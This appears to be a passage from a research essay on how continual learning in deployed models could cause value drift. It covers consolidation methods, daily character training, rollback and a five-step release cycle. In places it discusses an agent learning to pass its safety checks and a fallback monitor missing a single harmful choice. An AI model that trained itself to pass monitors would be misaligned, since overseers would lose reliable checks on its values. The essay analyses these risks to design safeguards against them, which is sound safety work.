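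Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, make more lasting changes. Their method periodically activates new parameters in a slower part of the model and trains them to reproduce what a faster part has learned, which protects the older parameters from being overwritten. In a second phase, called dreaming, the model generates its own practice material and trains on it with reinforcement learning. Both phases change the weights, and downscaling is not among the method's main components. They tested the method on learning new facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning. They report that the results support the sleep phase, but they did not test values either.

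Dreaming could make value drift worse, because a model whose values had drifted might reinforce the drift by training on its own output. This could happen even if the output contained no opinions. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment, models passed on political leanings through training on such output.

In *SCM* (2026), "sleep" downscales links between concepts in a language model's external memory. This could change which memories the model uses, but not the size of its weights.

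### Consolidation at several speeds

Consolidation can also run continuously. Chua, Precup and Richards (2026), in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, keep a chain of copies of an agent's parameters. Ordinary learning changes only the first copy. Each copy then moves slightly towards its neighbours:

change in uₖ = ηₖ[gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ)]

Here uₖ is the kth copy, each g sets how strongly two neighbouring copies pull on each other, and ηₖ sets how fast the kth copy changes. Later copies change more slowly. The last one is also pulled towards zero, much as in weight decay.

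Slow copies resist brief disturbances but not long ones. If a faulty reward shifts the first copy immediately and a slow copy closes 0.1% of the gap at each update, the slow copy has moved about 10% of the way after 100 updates and can still pull the first copy back once the fault ends. After 3,000 updates, it has moved 95% of the way and preserves the bad judgement.

Chua and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated robot whose body mass changed gradually, and in a maze where the floor became more or less slippery. Over five runs of each experiment, the chain and elastic weight consolidation both beat methods that reset the last layer or the least-used units. Six or nine copies worked better than three. Giving the competing agents larger networks didn't close the gap. These results suggest that frequent resets are a poor choice for an agent whose world changes slowly, although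 Chua and colleagues measured performance and did not measure plasticity directly. The method requires plain gradient descent, because Adam disrupts the different speeds.

The maze experiments also tested whether agents could adapt when the rewards changed. In one task, a green box gave a reward of +1 and a yellow box gave −1, and the next task reversed these rewards. Agents went through the pair of tasks twice. Those with the chain reached a set level of performance in fewer steps than those with resets, so stability did not prevent useful changes in preference.

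The best results under large changes came from applying the chain to successor features, which separate what an agent expects from how much it matters:

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The list ψ predicts the consequences of an action, and w gives the value of each one. For the database agent, ψ might predict completed repairs and lost records, and w would set the trade-off between them. Chua and colleagues consolidated ψ and let w keep adapting to the reward. This stabilizes the agent's predictions more than its values. A designer who wanted stable values could instead hold w fixed or change it only after review, but no known experiment has tested this.

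### A little character training every day

Developers currently do most safety training after a model has learned its main skills, so nothing later overwrites it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and warns that continual learning removes it. As a remedy, the post suggests giving the model a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment.

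The post proposes adding character training to a cycle like the one Jackson and colleagues built for Composer, but this is untested. Jackson and colleagues describe no character training and no test of values. In a test with real users, the updated Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Frequent retraining can therefore improve a product, but these figures don't measure whether the model's values stay the same.

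Character training usually starts from a written description of how the model should behave. *A list of research directions in character training* describes a method in which the model first learns from a stronger model that is given the description. The model then trains on its own reflections about the description and on ten-turn conversations between two copies of itself.

The closest evidence that a small amount of training on values might work comes from OpenAI, which mixed a small fraction of data rewarding beneficial traits into otherwise standard reinforcement learning. The company reports broad improvements in alignment beyond the situations in that data. But OpenAI did this within a single training process, while a daily consolidation phase would have to counteract new pressures hundreds of times.

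Whether character training succeeded would depend on how much of the drift it reversed. Suppose the database agent prefers the safe repair by 0.1, and each day's work reduces that preference by 0.02. If character training then reverses a quarter of the accumulated reduction each time, the preference settles at 0.04 and the agent keeps choosing the safe repair. If it reverses only a tenth, the agent prefers the risky repair by the eighth release. Developers would have to measure the drift to know which case they were in.

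Daily character training that used only conversations could hide drift, as chat-style safety training did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. The training itself also needs checking for harmful effects, since *Character training side effects* explores adding prompts to reduce harmful behaviour in character-trained models.

### Making a bad day permanent

The main danger of consolidation is that it makes the day's lessons last, including the bad ones. If the database agent's reward fails to penalize lost records for a day, replay will rehearse the mistake, transfer will move it into slower weights, and downscaling may remove weaker judgements that oppose it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* adds that a model stores its safety training in the same weights that later learning changes, so nothing separates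 the parts that should change from those that should not.

An offline phase also gives developers a chance to catch bad updates. An agent that updates after every action may act on a bad lesson before anyone notices it. If it updates only offline, developers can train and examine a copy while the old version keeps working, and discard the copy if it has learned something bad. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* treats people's ability to undo an update and to understand what the agent has stored as the two properties that matter most for safety.

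This answer is convincing only if developers run the tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the biggest drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, since every safety review and outside approval applies to one exact set of weights. Repeating a full review each day could cost more than the training. Developers would probably run a short test daily and a full one less often, so some kinds of drift could build up between full tests.

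### One cycle, from collection to release

A full cycle for the database agent would have five steps:

1. **Collect.** The agent works with fixed weights while its developers record its actions and the results. Cursor already does this on a large scale.
2. **Screen.** Developers look for faulty rewards and harmful examples. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), a system that retrains small language models in production, writes new test inputs to confirm that an apparent weakness is systematic before it trains on it. This screens for errors in performance, and a screen for values would be harder to build because ordinary-looking data can carry them.
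3. **Consolidate.** A copy of the agent trains on the approved data and some older examples, with any downscaling or character training afterwards. Experiments have tested these operations separately, but not as a way of preserving values. *Pioneer Agent* restarts from the original base model every time, so weight growth can't accumulate from one cycle to the next. Drift could still return through the data.
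4. **Check norms and preferences.** Developers measure each module's weight norm, compare the copy's paired choices with those of the current and day 0 versions, and test whether a changed reward can still correct its judgement. No known deployed system performs this whole check.
5. **Release or roll back.** Developers release the copy if it passes. Otherwise they keep the current version and investigate the data before trying again.

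*Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) tested a release rule of this kind, although it updated a forecasting model's written instructions rather than its weights. The rule accepts new instructions only if they beat the old ones on held-out data. In the one cycle the paper reports, forecasts of search trends had broken down after a change in the data. The accepted update repaired them but slightly worsened forecasts in other areas, so the paper recommends using it only for search trends. A values check that reported only an average score could miss a similar trade-off.

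Frequent releases also create more chances for testing errors. An agent updated every five hours goes through about 1,750 updates a year. If 1% of them damaged its values and the check caught 90% of those, one or two harmful updates would still get through each year. The damage could last, because the next cycle would start from the harmful version.

The agent may also learn to pass the check. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent which learns from a monitor's scores in effect trains to get past that monitor. Developers should therefore keep the test questions and results out of the agent's training data and replace some questions regularly. Even then, adjusting a rejected update until it passes selects for agents that do well on the test.

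A fallback during use could limit the harm from an update that wrongly passes its checks. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* suggests measuring how much the updated agent's output differs from what its original, audited version would have produced, and switching to the audited version when the total difference exceeds a limit. The limit would have to be loose enough for the agent to use what it has learned, so the fallback could miss a single harmful choice, such as the risky repair, if it differs from the safe one by only a few words.
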